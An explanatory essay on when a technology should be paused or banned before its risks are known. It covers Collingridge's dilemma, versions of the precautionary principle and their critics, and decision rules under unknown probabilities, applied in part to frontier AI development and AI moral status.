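# When should a technology be halted before its risks are understood? Answers from philosophy and physics

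## Why is it hard to know when to stop a technology?

Halting a technology means stopping people from researching, developing or using it. A halt can be a pause, which lasts for a fixed time or until some condition is met, or a ban, which is permanent. In the 1970s, for example, biologists paused some early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) while they worked out whether an altered organism might spread out of control. Philosophers, physicists, economists and lawyers have written about such decisions, which usually have to be made before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is.

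Decision-makers can let a technology proceed, slow it down, pause it or ban it at the stage of research, development (turning research findings into a working product) or use. The legal scholar Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that much research depends on public money, which governments can withhold, and that the researchers in a field are few and in close touch. Customers are numerous and not in close contact with one another. Halting research is therefore easier than halting use, but there is less evidence to justify a halt at the research stage.

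### Two ways to be wrong

A needless halt stops a technology that would have turned out safe, while a missed halt allows one that turns out to be catastrophic. Without more knowledge, reducing the chance of one mistake increases the chance of the other. For example, a government that halts technologies on slight suspicion will stop many harmless ones.

Halting a technology needlessly also does harm. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes regulation, like technology, as carrying both opportunities and risks, because a rule that reduces one harm may cause another. For example, by the estimates Parson cites, the 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually have caused about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Estimates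 for Chernobyl vary widely, and the comparison leaves out nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons, which Parson regards as the most serious unresolved risks. Still, replacing reactors with coal does not necessarily make a country safer.

The two mistakes stop being comparable when one of them is irreversible, meaning it can't be undone, or only at prohibitive expense. Suppose a government pauses a technology for five years, learns that it was harmless, and lifts the pause. Five years of benefits are gone, and some people may have died for want of them, but the technology is still available. If the government instead lets the technology go on and it destroys something that nobody can restore, learning the truth afterwards doesn't help. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* quotes a passage in which the economists Arrow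 and Fisher conclude that anyone weighing an irreversible decision should reduce its expected benefits to account for the options it removes. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value.

This is a reason to fear missed halts more than unnecessary ones, but it does not justify halting everything. It holds only if the halt is reversible, and a ban may not be if it scatters the research teams or if no later government dares to lift it. It also does not show how likely the catastrophe is.

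Experience also doesn't clearly show which decisions were good. If a technology is halted, people never find out whether it would have been harmless. One that went ahead without disaster may have been safe all along, or people may have been lucky. Parson acknowledges this about the recombinant DNA experiments and the particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Nothing bad happened, but each case can still be read as a dangerous step that happened to turn out well. A lucky gamble is neither a needless halt nor a missed one, though the decision to take it may have been reckless.

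There is also a standing pressure to let a technology continue. Parson describes a usual pattern in which an innovation brings foreseen, concrete and immediate benefits to particular people, while its unforeseen and diffuse harms come later and fall on everybody. He cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can sustain. Political forces there favour an optimistic reading of the uncertainty, and boats overfish despite laws meant to prevent it.

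### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Nobody knows how dangerous it is" can mean several things. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. The science-policy researcher Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, adds ignorance, when "we don't know what we don't know". *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that the boundaries in Stirling's scheme depend on how much people know about the possible outcomes and the likelihood of each.

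Under risk, people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A gambler with fair dice is in this position, and an airline regulator with decades of accident statistics is close to it. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have no sound way to assign probabilities to them. Someone who lends money to a cousin to open a café knows that the café will either succeed or fail, but has no table of odds to look up. Engineers with a reactor of a new design know what a meltdown is, but don't have the operating record they would need to work out how often one would occur.

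Under ignorance, the list of possible harms is incomplete. A tenant who falls ill from a mould she has never heard of did not misjudge the odds, because she did not know to consider the illness. The standard technological example is chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists thought they were inert and benign until Molina and Rowland showed in 1974 that chlorine from them could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Even the most careful check for the known hazards of refrigerants would not have revealed this.

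Figures can make uncertainty look like risk. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a mature field with sophisticated methods. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude and, taken together, could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Yet many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, so a minister who read only one of these would have thought the matter settled.

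*Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction does not matter in practice. He holds that policy-makers almost always have some probabilities, if only subjective ones, and should use the best they have even when these are poor. This is a fair objection to using uncertainty as an excuse not to estimate, but it has less force in cases of ignorance. An engineer choosing a refrigerant in the 1930s could at most have set aside some probability for "something nobody has thought of", with little basis for deciding how much. Nor does research always move a case from ignorance towards risk, since a discovery can cast doubt on what people thought they knew, as it did with chlorofluorocarbons.

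### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained the problem with waiting until a technology causes harm before stopping it. He reasoned that to avoid a harmful effect, people must know about it and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

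Collingridge's own example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the design of cars or the rules for using them would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the lead in petrol. Several decades later, people knew about the damage but could do little about cars.

Over time, a technology becomes entrenched. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing one means changing many. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. People come to depend on it too, and the firms and workers who make their living from it will fight to keep it. Forecasts can entrench a technology further through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they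 build generously in case it does. Consumers use more because the supply is plentiful, the forecast comes true, and the planners build again. Throughout, no one finds it cheaper to try something else. Experts may also shield a technology from criticism. Genus and Stirling recall that the leading scientific authority on lead in the 1930s dominated his field so thoroughly that his findings fixed a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

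Collingridge also proposed a remedy, though summaries of his work often leave it out and make him sound like a fatalist. He thought that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, so he gave up on prediction and focused on the cost of change. He argued that people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. In practice, as Genus and Stirling set it out, this means keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that still perform tolerably when somebody has judged wrongly, and choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. Building many small power stations instead of a few enormous ones, for example, makes it easier to change course but gives up economies of scale, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive.

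Croy objects that this approach still depends on prediction. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or decide how much to spend on being able to change course. Unforeseen mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be trivial, and a society looking for a cure for AIDS may reasonably prefer speed to flexibility. He concludes that some of the options under development should be easy to correct, but not necessarily all.

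Croy is right that the remedy needs some foresight, but it may not need much. Collingridge found warning signs that people can spot before they know a technology's effects: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle and system-built tower blocks. And if one of the possible mistakes is irreversible, even a rough idea of its severity is a reason to pay for the means of correcting course. A more awkward objection is Liebert and Schmidt's warning that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might develop no new technologies at all.

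The same test applies to a halt. A pause with a review date is easy to correct if it proves needless, much easier than a permanent ban. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators, by default, review and revise their rules for emerging technologies as they learn. This is close to Collingridge's advice, applied to the regulation instead of the technology. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) also offers flexible regulation as one way out of the dilemma. The other way it offers, which Collingridge rejected, is to try to predict as early as possible which futures a technology might bring.

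### Where the dilemma is too simple

People have controlled some technologies in time, although the dilemma, taken literally, rules this out. New technologies often cause harm in ways that are already understood. Parson remarks that even a disruptive invention does not change the periodic table, so if a new factory process gives off a known pollutant, chemists can say a good deal about the damage before the factory opens. He credits this kind of foresight with most of the successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years. Croy similarly argues that people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car.

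Changing a technology late sometimes works. Regulators made manufacturers clean up their cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Engineers learned to run airliners and reactors with several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next, even though nobody could calculate every path to an accident. Parson cautions that catching up works only if nature can tolerate the delay. Regulators who arrive twenty years late can clean the air over a city, but they cannot reverse a sudden collapse. The historical record is therefore least reassuring about irreversible harms, which matter most when weighing the risk of a needless halt against the risk of a missed one.

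Climate change departs from the dilemma in the opposite way. Scientists have known its basic mechanism for more than a century, but that early knowledge did not lead to early control. Understanding a technology's risks and being able to act on them are separate conditions, and a society can lack either one whether the technology is new or old.

Parson expects the most trouble from harms with newly discovered mechanisms, technologies whose dangers depend on how people choose to use them, and technologies that nobody can define sharply. He lists artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and climate engineering in the last group. Each of these names covers very different activities, so a rule aimed at the name will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

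### What there is to halt in AI

Recent writers on AI policy find the same dilemma in their field. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became known only after it was widely deployed. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that companies keep deploying such systems in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise a harm only after it has become serious. These observations are not enough to determine what a government should stop, and answering that question requires a few terms.

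A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers, often over weeks or months, first using large amounts of text and other data and then using tasks with a reward for success. Developers don't program the model's abilities by hand, so they learn much of what it can do by testing it. Deployment means putting the trained model to use, whether inside the company that made it, through a product, or by publishing the numbers for anyone to download. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

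Halting the training of frontier models prevents more capable ones from being created, while halting deployment stops anyone but the developer from using a model that already exists. A company that changes its mind after deployment can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall one whose weights others have already copied.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, with less and less human work. If it speeds up development, people have less time to learn about the technology before it becomes hard to change. Recursive self-improvement also makes research harder to separate from use, because a company whose models help build the next generation is already relying on technology it may not yet have released.

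## Must a technology be proved safe before it goes ahead?

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a warning alone is sometimes reason enough to hold back a technology. He thought that older moral theories could not cope with modern technology. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, he wrote that they all assumed that the human condition was fixed and that the range of human action, and therefore of responsibility, was narrow. A careless farmer in 1500 could ruin his own fields and perhaps his neighbour's, while modern industry can change the climate for centuries.

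Jonas therefore proposed a new duty. People must act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", as Bertrand Guillaume (2019) quotes him in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*. The word "genuine" matters because Jonas wanted to protect more than bare survival. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he held that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". A woman may risk her own savings on a business, but on Jonas's view no possible gain justifies risking humanity.

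People need forecasts to apply this duty, but forecasters disagree. Jonas advised listening to those who warn of catastrophe, a method he called the "heuristics of fear". The power of technology exceeds people's ability to predict its effects, and he did not expect research ever to close that gap. Wrongly believing an optimistic forecast is also worse than wrongly believing a pessimistic one, because the mistake may be irreversible.

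This advice has no obvious limit. Guillaume explains that in Jonas's ethics the mere possibility of the worst is enough to settle the matter, whatever its probability. That leaves no way to dismiss a far-fetched fear, or to choose between a gloomy forecast about the technology and a gloomy forecast about life without it. Harris and Holm, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also argue that systematically discounting good news distorts people's beliefs and may do more harm than good. The philosopher Stephen John answers that regulators want to prevent harm while researchers want the truth, so the two can use different standards of evidence. A toxicologist could then publish the odds as she finds them, and an official could refuse a permit on weaker evidence than a journal would accept. This seems the better way to be cautious, because nobody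 has to misread the evidence.

Jonas also speculated that it might take a benign tyranny, or a "noble lie", to make people accept the necessary sacrifices. Critics have called him authoritarian for this. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads these passages as warnings that Jonas meant to frighten people into changing course while they still had a choice.

### Rio and Wingspread

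Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundation for the precautionary principle, although he never mentioned it. The principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before there is scientific proof of it. Its name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "care beforehand", a term from environmental policy of the 1970s. The principle is milder than Jonas's ethics. Guillaume points out that precautionary measures are provisional and officials adjust them as they learn more, whereas Jonas stated an absolute duty.

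Much of the support for the principle came from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger until scientists had proved the link with lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

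In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a bolder statement. It says that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. The proponent of the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. Those deciding must work openly and democratically and consider every alternative, including no action.

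Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is not a valid reason to delay a protective measure, but a government can still delay one because it costs too much. The Wingspread Statement calls for action and has no clause about cost and no threshold of severity. On the wording alone, a skin cream that might give some people a rash would therefore fall under Wingspread but not under Rio.

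### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson noticed in 2002 that the many versions of the precautionary principle share a structure: each specifies a harm, a degree of evidence that an activity will cause it, and a remedy to apply when the evidence reaches that degree. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three parts as adjustable. A version is stronger if a lesser harm or weaker evidence is enough to trigger it, or if its remedy is more drastic.

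One example is the gene drive, a genetic alteration that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Biologists hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Critics fear that it could irreversibly damage an ecosystem. The table shows the three parts for this case. Its first row follows Rio, and the other two adapt examples from Steel.

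| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full certainty | Regulators may not cite the missing proof as a reason to put off cost-effective steps, such as trials in cages |
| Intermediate | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence that a release will cause it | Use another method, such as bed nets or vaccines, if one is feasible |
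| Strong | Irreversible harm | The harm is possible | Ban the release |

The weak version leaves regulators to work out most of the policy. Steel regards a rule of this kind as a restriction on how people decide, which rules out any method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The strong version requires a definite action, but almost no evidence is needed to trigger it, since hardly any outcome of releasing a living creature is strictly impossible.

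### Does the strong version forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the principle. In *Precautions & nature* he accepts that no reasonable person could object to the weak versions, but he argues that the strongest ones are incoherent because every option carries some risk, including a halt. Releasing the gene drive might do irreversible harm, so the strong version bans it. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a ban might allow some of those deaths. Death is irreversible, so the strong version forbids the ban too, and regulators cannot obey it whatever they do. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to fixate on one threat at a time.

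Steel replies that a remedy has to pass two tests. It must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it does not also rule it out. It must also be efficient, meaning that people should prefer the less costly of the consistent remedies. In the gene-drive case, a ban under the strong version fails the consistency test, so regulators need a different version. Steel thus keeps the family of versions but gives up the idea that one version suits every case. He mentions pre-emptive war and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to illustrate what the tests might exclude. If the mere possibility of mass death were enough to justify an invasion, it would also be enough to forbid one, because wars cause mass death.

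Earlier defenders had tried other replies, which Steel finds inadequate. Some proposed ignoring any harm whose evidence falls below a fixed level, but the evidence that a halt would cause harm may also be above that level, as it is with malaria. Per Sandin suggested that precaution only makes sense relative to a particular danger. On his view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, whether or not this helps resistant bacteria spread. Steel answers that there is no good reason to leave a plausible harm out of the decision, and that doing so only confirms Sunstein's suspicion. Others argued that the duty not to cause harm is weightier than the duty to prevent it. But imposing a ban is itself an action, so the weightier duty would also apply to the harms the ban causes. Stephen Gardiner confines the principle to cases where, among other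 conditions, very little is lost by taking precautions, and Steel thinks this comes close to making it trivial.

Steel's own reply works well for chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans. One version of the principle restricts any activity for which scientists know a plausible mechanism leading to catastrophe. Chemists had such a mechanism by 1974, when they learned that chlorofluorocarbons threatened the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned the chemicals from most spray cans. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to flammable propellants such as butane. Butane can burn somebody, but nobody knew of a plausible way it could cause a catastrophe, so the same version did not rule out the ban. The switch was also inexpensive. Shutting down refrigerators at once would have spoiled food and medicines, but that step could wait until chemists had found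 substitutes. Still, a consistency test can only account for harms that somebody has thought of. The hydrofluorocarbons that later replaced the older chemicals in many refrigerators are powerful greenhouse gases.

The reply is harder to defend in the case of gene drives. If human deaths count as a harm, the evidence about malaria is far better than the evidence about ecological ruin, so any version that requires good evidence will rule out a ban before it rules out a release. Someone who wants the ban can avoid this by defining the harm as "irreversible damage to an ecosystem". Malaria deaths then no longer count, and the ban becomes consistent. This is very close to Sandin's treatment of antibiotics, which Steel rejected. Steel expects people to pick a version after thinking carefully about the particular case, and he would presumably refuse such a convenient definition, but the consistency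 test does not exclude it.

Regulators could compromise on several years of cage trials, followed by a release on a remote island. That would avoid paralysis, but people would keep dying of malaria during the trials. Neither of Steel's tests shows how many of those deaths to accept in order to reduce an unknown risk of ecological disaster.

### Peterson's proof of incoherence

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself in practice. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that even a very weak version, which he thought every supporter would have to accept, conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. He was criticizing the principle as a rule for choosing between options, and thought it might still guide people's beliefs.

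Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument. The decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and has a rough idea of their likelihood, such as "not very likely", but no numbers. Some outcomes are so bad that they count as "fatal", which here just means that they fall below a cut-off. Peterson then assumes four things:

- **Precaution:** if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. This holds when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
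- **The Archimedean condition:** suppose a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but non-fatal one becomes more likely. Then some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for the change exactly.
- **Dominance:** people should not prefer an option if another does at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order:** people can rank any two options, and their rankings do not go round in a circle.

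Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four. He found the last three reasonable and so rejected the precautionary principle.

The Archimedean condition is the disputed premise. An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows what it means. A gamble offers equal chances, 25% each, of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Now change the chances to 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The best result has become less likely, but so has the worst. The average result, with each gain or loss weighted by its probability, is zero both before and after:

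0.15 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 − 0.35 × 5 − 0.15 × 10 = 0

Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent between the two gambles. But if losing 10 means losing everything, a cautious person may well prefer the second, and so deny that the changes cancel out.

Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but denies that supporters of precaution have to accept the Archimedean condition, which assumes that people can always balance ordinary benefits against a fatal outcome. Supporters distinguish fatal from non-fatal outcomes precisely because they think ordinary benefits cannot make up for a fatal one. Anyone who believes in precaution, as Peterson describes it, will therefore reject the condition and never hold all four of the proof's assumptions. Boyer-Kassem adds that it may be unfair to set an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

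He also thinks Peterson's version of precaution is a poor one, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant where the repair team can use method X or method Y. He gives no percentages, so the ones here are invented. Suppose only one fault can be present. Method Y kills the team if it is fault A, which has a 20% chance, and method X kills them if it is any of four other faults, each with a chance of about 10%. The team has a 20% chance of dying with Y and about a 40% chance with X, so any cautious person would choose Y. Under Peterson's rule, we would compare 20% with 10% and choose X. If somebody relabelled the four faults as one, we would have to switch to Y, although nothing in the plant had changed.

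Boyer-Kassem also objects that the proof requires a complete list of outcomes, while writers such as Stirling and Gee think the principle matters most under ignorance, when no such list exists. This objection limits where the proof applies, but it gives the principle's supporters little to use instead, because a rule that compares the chances of fatal outcomes doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of.

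Peterson and Boyer-Kassem have not settled whether the precautionary principle is incoherent. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson claimed he could answer each of Boyer-Kassem's objections, but Boyer-Kassem stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Other philosophers also disagree about the question. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* quotes Sprenger, who finds Peterson's result convincing.

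Boyer-Kassem seems right that believing in precaution is not a contradiction. But rejecting the Archimedean condition means refusing to weigh fatal outcomes against ordinary benefits, and how hard that is to defend depends on which outcomes count as fatal. If ten deaths count, as they do in the reactor example, hardly anyone will refuse to weigh them. Governments, for example, build tunnels even though workers sometimes die in them. The refusal is much easier to defend if only the end of humanity counts, and Jonas would have welcomed it.

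### Who has to prove what?

The philosopher Max More, a transhumanist who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, proposed a "proactionary principle" as the opposing view. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that before restricting a technology, people should judge its risks by the available science rather than popular fears. They should also consider the harm a restriction would do, including the opportunities it would close off, and keep any measure in proportion to the probability and size of the harm it is meant to prevent. He observes that the most important inventions were neither obvious nor well understood when they first appeared, and he therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction.

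Steel could accept much of this, since he also wants proportionate remedies and counts the harm they do. The main disagreement is about cases where the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears the burden of proof loses them. The Wingspread statement places that burden on the inventor, More's principle places it on the regulator, and Rio does not assign it. Given the Collingridge dilemma, the evidence will be inconclusive for most early decisions, so who bears the burden will often decide the outcome.

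Neither rule works if taken literally. No inventor can prove the absence of harms that nobody has imagined. An inventor could meet the demand if "proof" meant passing every known test, but chlorofluorocarbons would have passed in the 1930s, decades before anyone discovered that they damage the ozone layer. More's rule fails because there may be no conclusive evidence of a catastrophe until it happens. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recalls how small island states warned that "the proof, we fear, will kill us" during the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when scientists agreed less firmly than they do now that people were causing the warming.

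It is more useful to ask how much evidence of safety people should require, and who should provide it. Steel describes the view that deciding how much is enough is partly a value judgement, because people must weigh the possible harm against what would be lost through a needless restriction. If so, they should require more evidence when the harm would be more severe or harder to undo. Drug regulation already works roughly this way. A manufacturer has to test a drug on patients before selling it, and regulators approve it if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. They do not require proof that it is harmless, and they keep watching for side effects after approval.

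More's principle suits technologies whose failures are local and repairable, such as a new kind of bicycle brake. The Wingspread rule is more reasonable where a single failure could do irreversible harm. In both cases it makes sense for the developer to produce most of the evidence, because it has the data and usually the money. A regulator can require this without presuming that the technology is dangerous.

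### Precaution applied to AI

Writers on AI have recently applied the principle to harm that AI might do to people and to harm that people might do to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a paper on international law, addresses the first kind, arguing that enough leading experts now fear for humanity to meet Rio's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. It also cites an advisory opinion on climate change in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take a precautionary approach even where the science is uncertain.

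In Manson's terms, the experts have identified a grave enough harm and have some evidence for it. Chemists had stronger evidence about ozone because they could describe the reaction that did the damage. The experts' alarm also does not determine the remedy. Rio covers only cost-effective measures, which might mean compulsory testing or reporting rather than a halt. A 2025 statement went much further, calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, which puts the burden of proof on the developers.

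Steel's consistency test also applies to a halt in AI. Suppose a plausible mechanism leading to catastrophe is enough to justify halting the training of frontier models. The halt might delay new medicines, but it could still be consistent, because that loss would be serious but not a catastrophe of the same kind. The halt would be inconsistent if it could itself lead to catastrophe through an equally plausible mechanism, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

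*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) is about harm to AI systems. It applies precaution only when there is scientific uncertainty about a harm, the harm would be serious or irreversible, and inaction carries a greater risk than a proportionate measure. Nobody can currently tell whether advanced AI systems have consciousness or interests. If they do, the paper argues, treating them as mere objects would be comparable to past moral catastrophes. It favours giving some of them a limited legal status because nobody can rule out their moral importance.

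That is the evidence condition of the strong version, and Sunstein's objection applies to it. Nobody can rule out that giving machines legal status would help companies escape blame for what their products do. The third condition is meant to prevent this sort of deadlock by comparing the risks of acting with those of not acting. But the comparison requires at least a rough idea of how likely the systems are to matter morally, which people lack.

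*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines a more moderate version, which calls for low-cost measures to reduce suffering in any AI system with a significant probability of sentience (the capacity to have feelings such as pain). This version needs a probability threshold below which no measures are necessary. Officials cannot apply it with confidence unless they can tell with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. Suppose they set the threshold at 10%, and competent researchers give estimates from below 1% to above 50%. The officials must then decide whose estimate to trust, without any help from the principle. Any rule that would halt AI development once the probability of catastrophe passed a certain figure has the same problem. Acting on the bare possibility, with no threshold, would avoid the problem, but that is the strong version again, under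 which a halt can be forbidden too.

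## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

A small table can show a simplified version of the decision whether to halt a technology. Suppose the technology will turn out either safe or dangerous, and a government can let it proceed or halt it. The numbers are invented and measure how good or bad each outcome is overall.

| | Technology is safe | Technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
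| Proceed | +100 | −1,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If p is the probability of danger, proceeding is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

and halting is worth 0. The government should therefore proceed only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, proceeding is worth 45. At 20%, it is worth −120. The break-even point depends on the size of the loss: if danger would cost L instead of 1,000, it is 100/(100 + L), so a loss of 10,000 lowers it to about 1%.

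The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, which formalises this kind of reasoning, as the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally. It lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to the theory. With a new technology, p may be unknown.

A rough range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls knowing only the range "bounded uncertainty". If experts agree only that p lies between 1% and 5%, the government can proceed, and if the range is 20% to 60%, it should halt. A range from 1% to 50% is too wide to support either choice.

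Another suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. In the table, p is then one half, proceeding is worth −450, and the government halts. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal. The answer also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. An official who distinguishes eleven safe outcomes and one dangerous one gets a p of 1/12 and proceeds.

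Maximin and minimax regret require no probabilities. Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That is halting, since its worst outcome is 0 and the worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000. Under minimax regret, one chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better one could have done. The maximum regret is 100 for halting, which forgoes that gain if the technology is safe, and 1,000 for proceeding, which brings a loss that halting would have prevented if the technology is dangerous, so halting is again the choice.

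The two rules agree here only because the loss is larger than the gain. If a safe technology were worth 5,000, a needless halt would be the more regrettable mistake, so minimax regret would favor proceeding while maximin would still favor halting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule of precaution because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

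The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin, and gives an example in which it disagrees with minimax regret. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Adding the chemical could lead to both, for a total of −17, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. But doing nothing when the chemical would have worked brings a regret of 7, while adding it when it is unnecessary or fails brings a regret of only 5, so the minimax regret choice is to add it. Hansson thinks that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he would leave the lake alone. That is a strange kind of caution, because it gives up the chance of saving the lake to avoid a smaller harm.

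Maximin also gives the same answer whatever anyone learns about p. It would require halting even if the chance of danger were one in a million and proceeding were worth almost the full 100. Its defenders therefore restrict it to special cases.

### When should the worst case decide?

Stephen Gardiner proposed the best-known restriction in 2006. He took it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst place, but he regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for unusual situations. Gardiner would apply it to a threat when four conditions hold:

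1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little for anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that nobody could accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Sunstein quotes an illustration from Gardiner in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the better choice, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. But if option A offered a cure for your daughter's fatal illness instead of $100, many parents would take it, although the worst case is the same.

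The second condition is therefore the hardest to meet for a technology with large benefits. Sunstein had objected that it confines the rule to trivial cases and excludes climate change, where precautions are very expensive. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, replied that gains should be measured by how much they would mean to people who already have the guaranteed minimum, not by their price in dollars. If people could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for some luxury goods, they might care little about the luxuries, however much these would have sold for.

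On that test, a technology that promised faster cars and better films could meet the condition even if it were worth trillions, but one that promised to cure most cancers could not, at least for people who have cancer. The 0 in the table is supposed to be an acceptable minimum, but for a patient with a year to live it means death. Sunstein, whose examples include artificial intelligence, warns that eliminating the worst case may also eliminate "miracles". A pause does less harm than a ban because the cure still arrives, though too late for some patients.

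Jonathan Aldred, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead thinks the condition holds when an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Even a technology that cured cancer would then meet the condition if its worst case were bad enough. This is the refusal to trade that Boyer-Kassem defended against Peterson, and it makes most sense when a technology might kill everyone, including the patients it was meant to cure. So a technology with very large benefits can meet the second condition only if a halt would leave everyone tolerably well off or the worst case is close to extinction.

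*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests a compromise that gives the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. For example, a cautious government could square the probability of the better outcome before using it. A 95% chance of safety would then count as about 90%, and the break-even point in the table would fall from 9% to about 4.7%. But like expected value, this rule needs a value for p.

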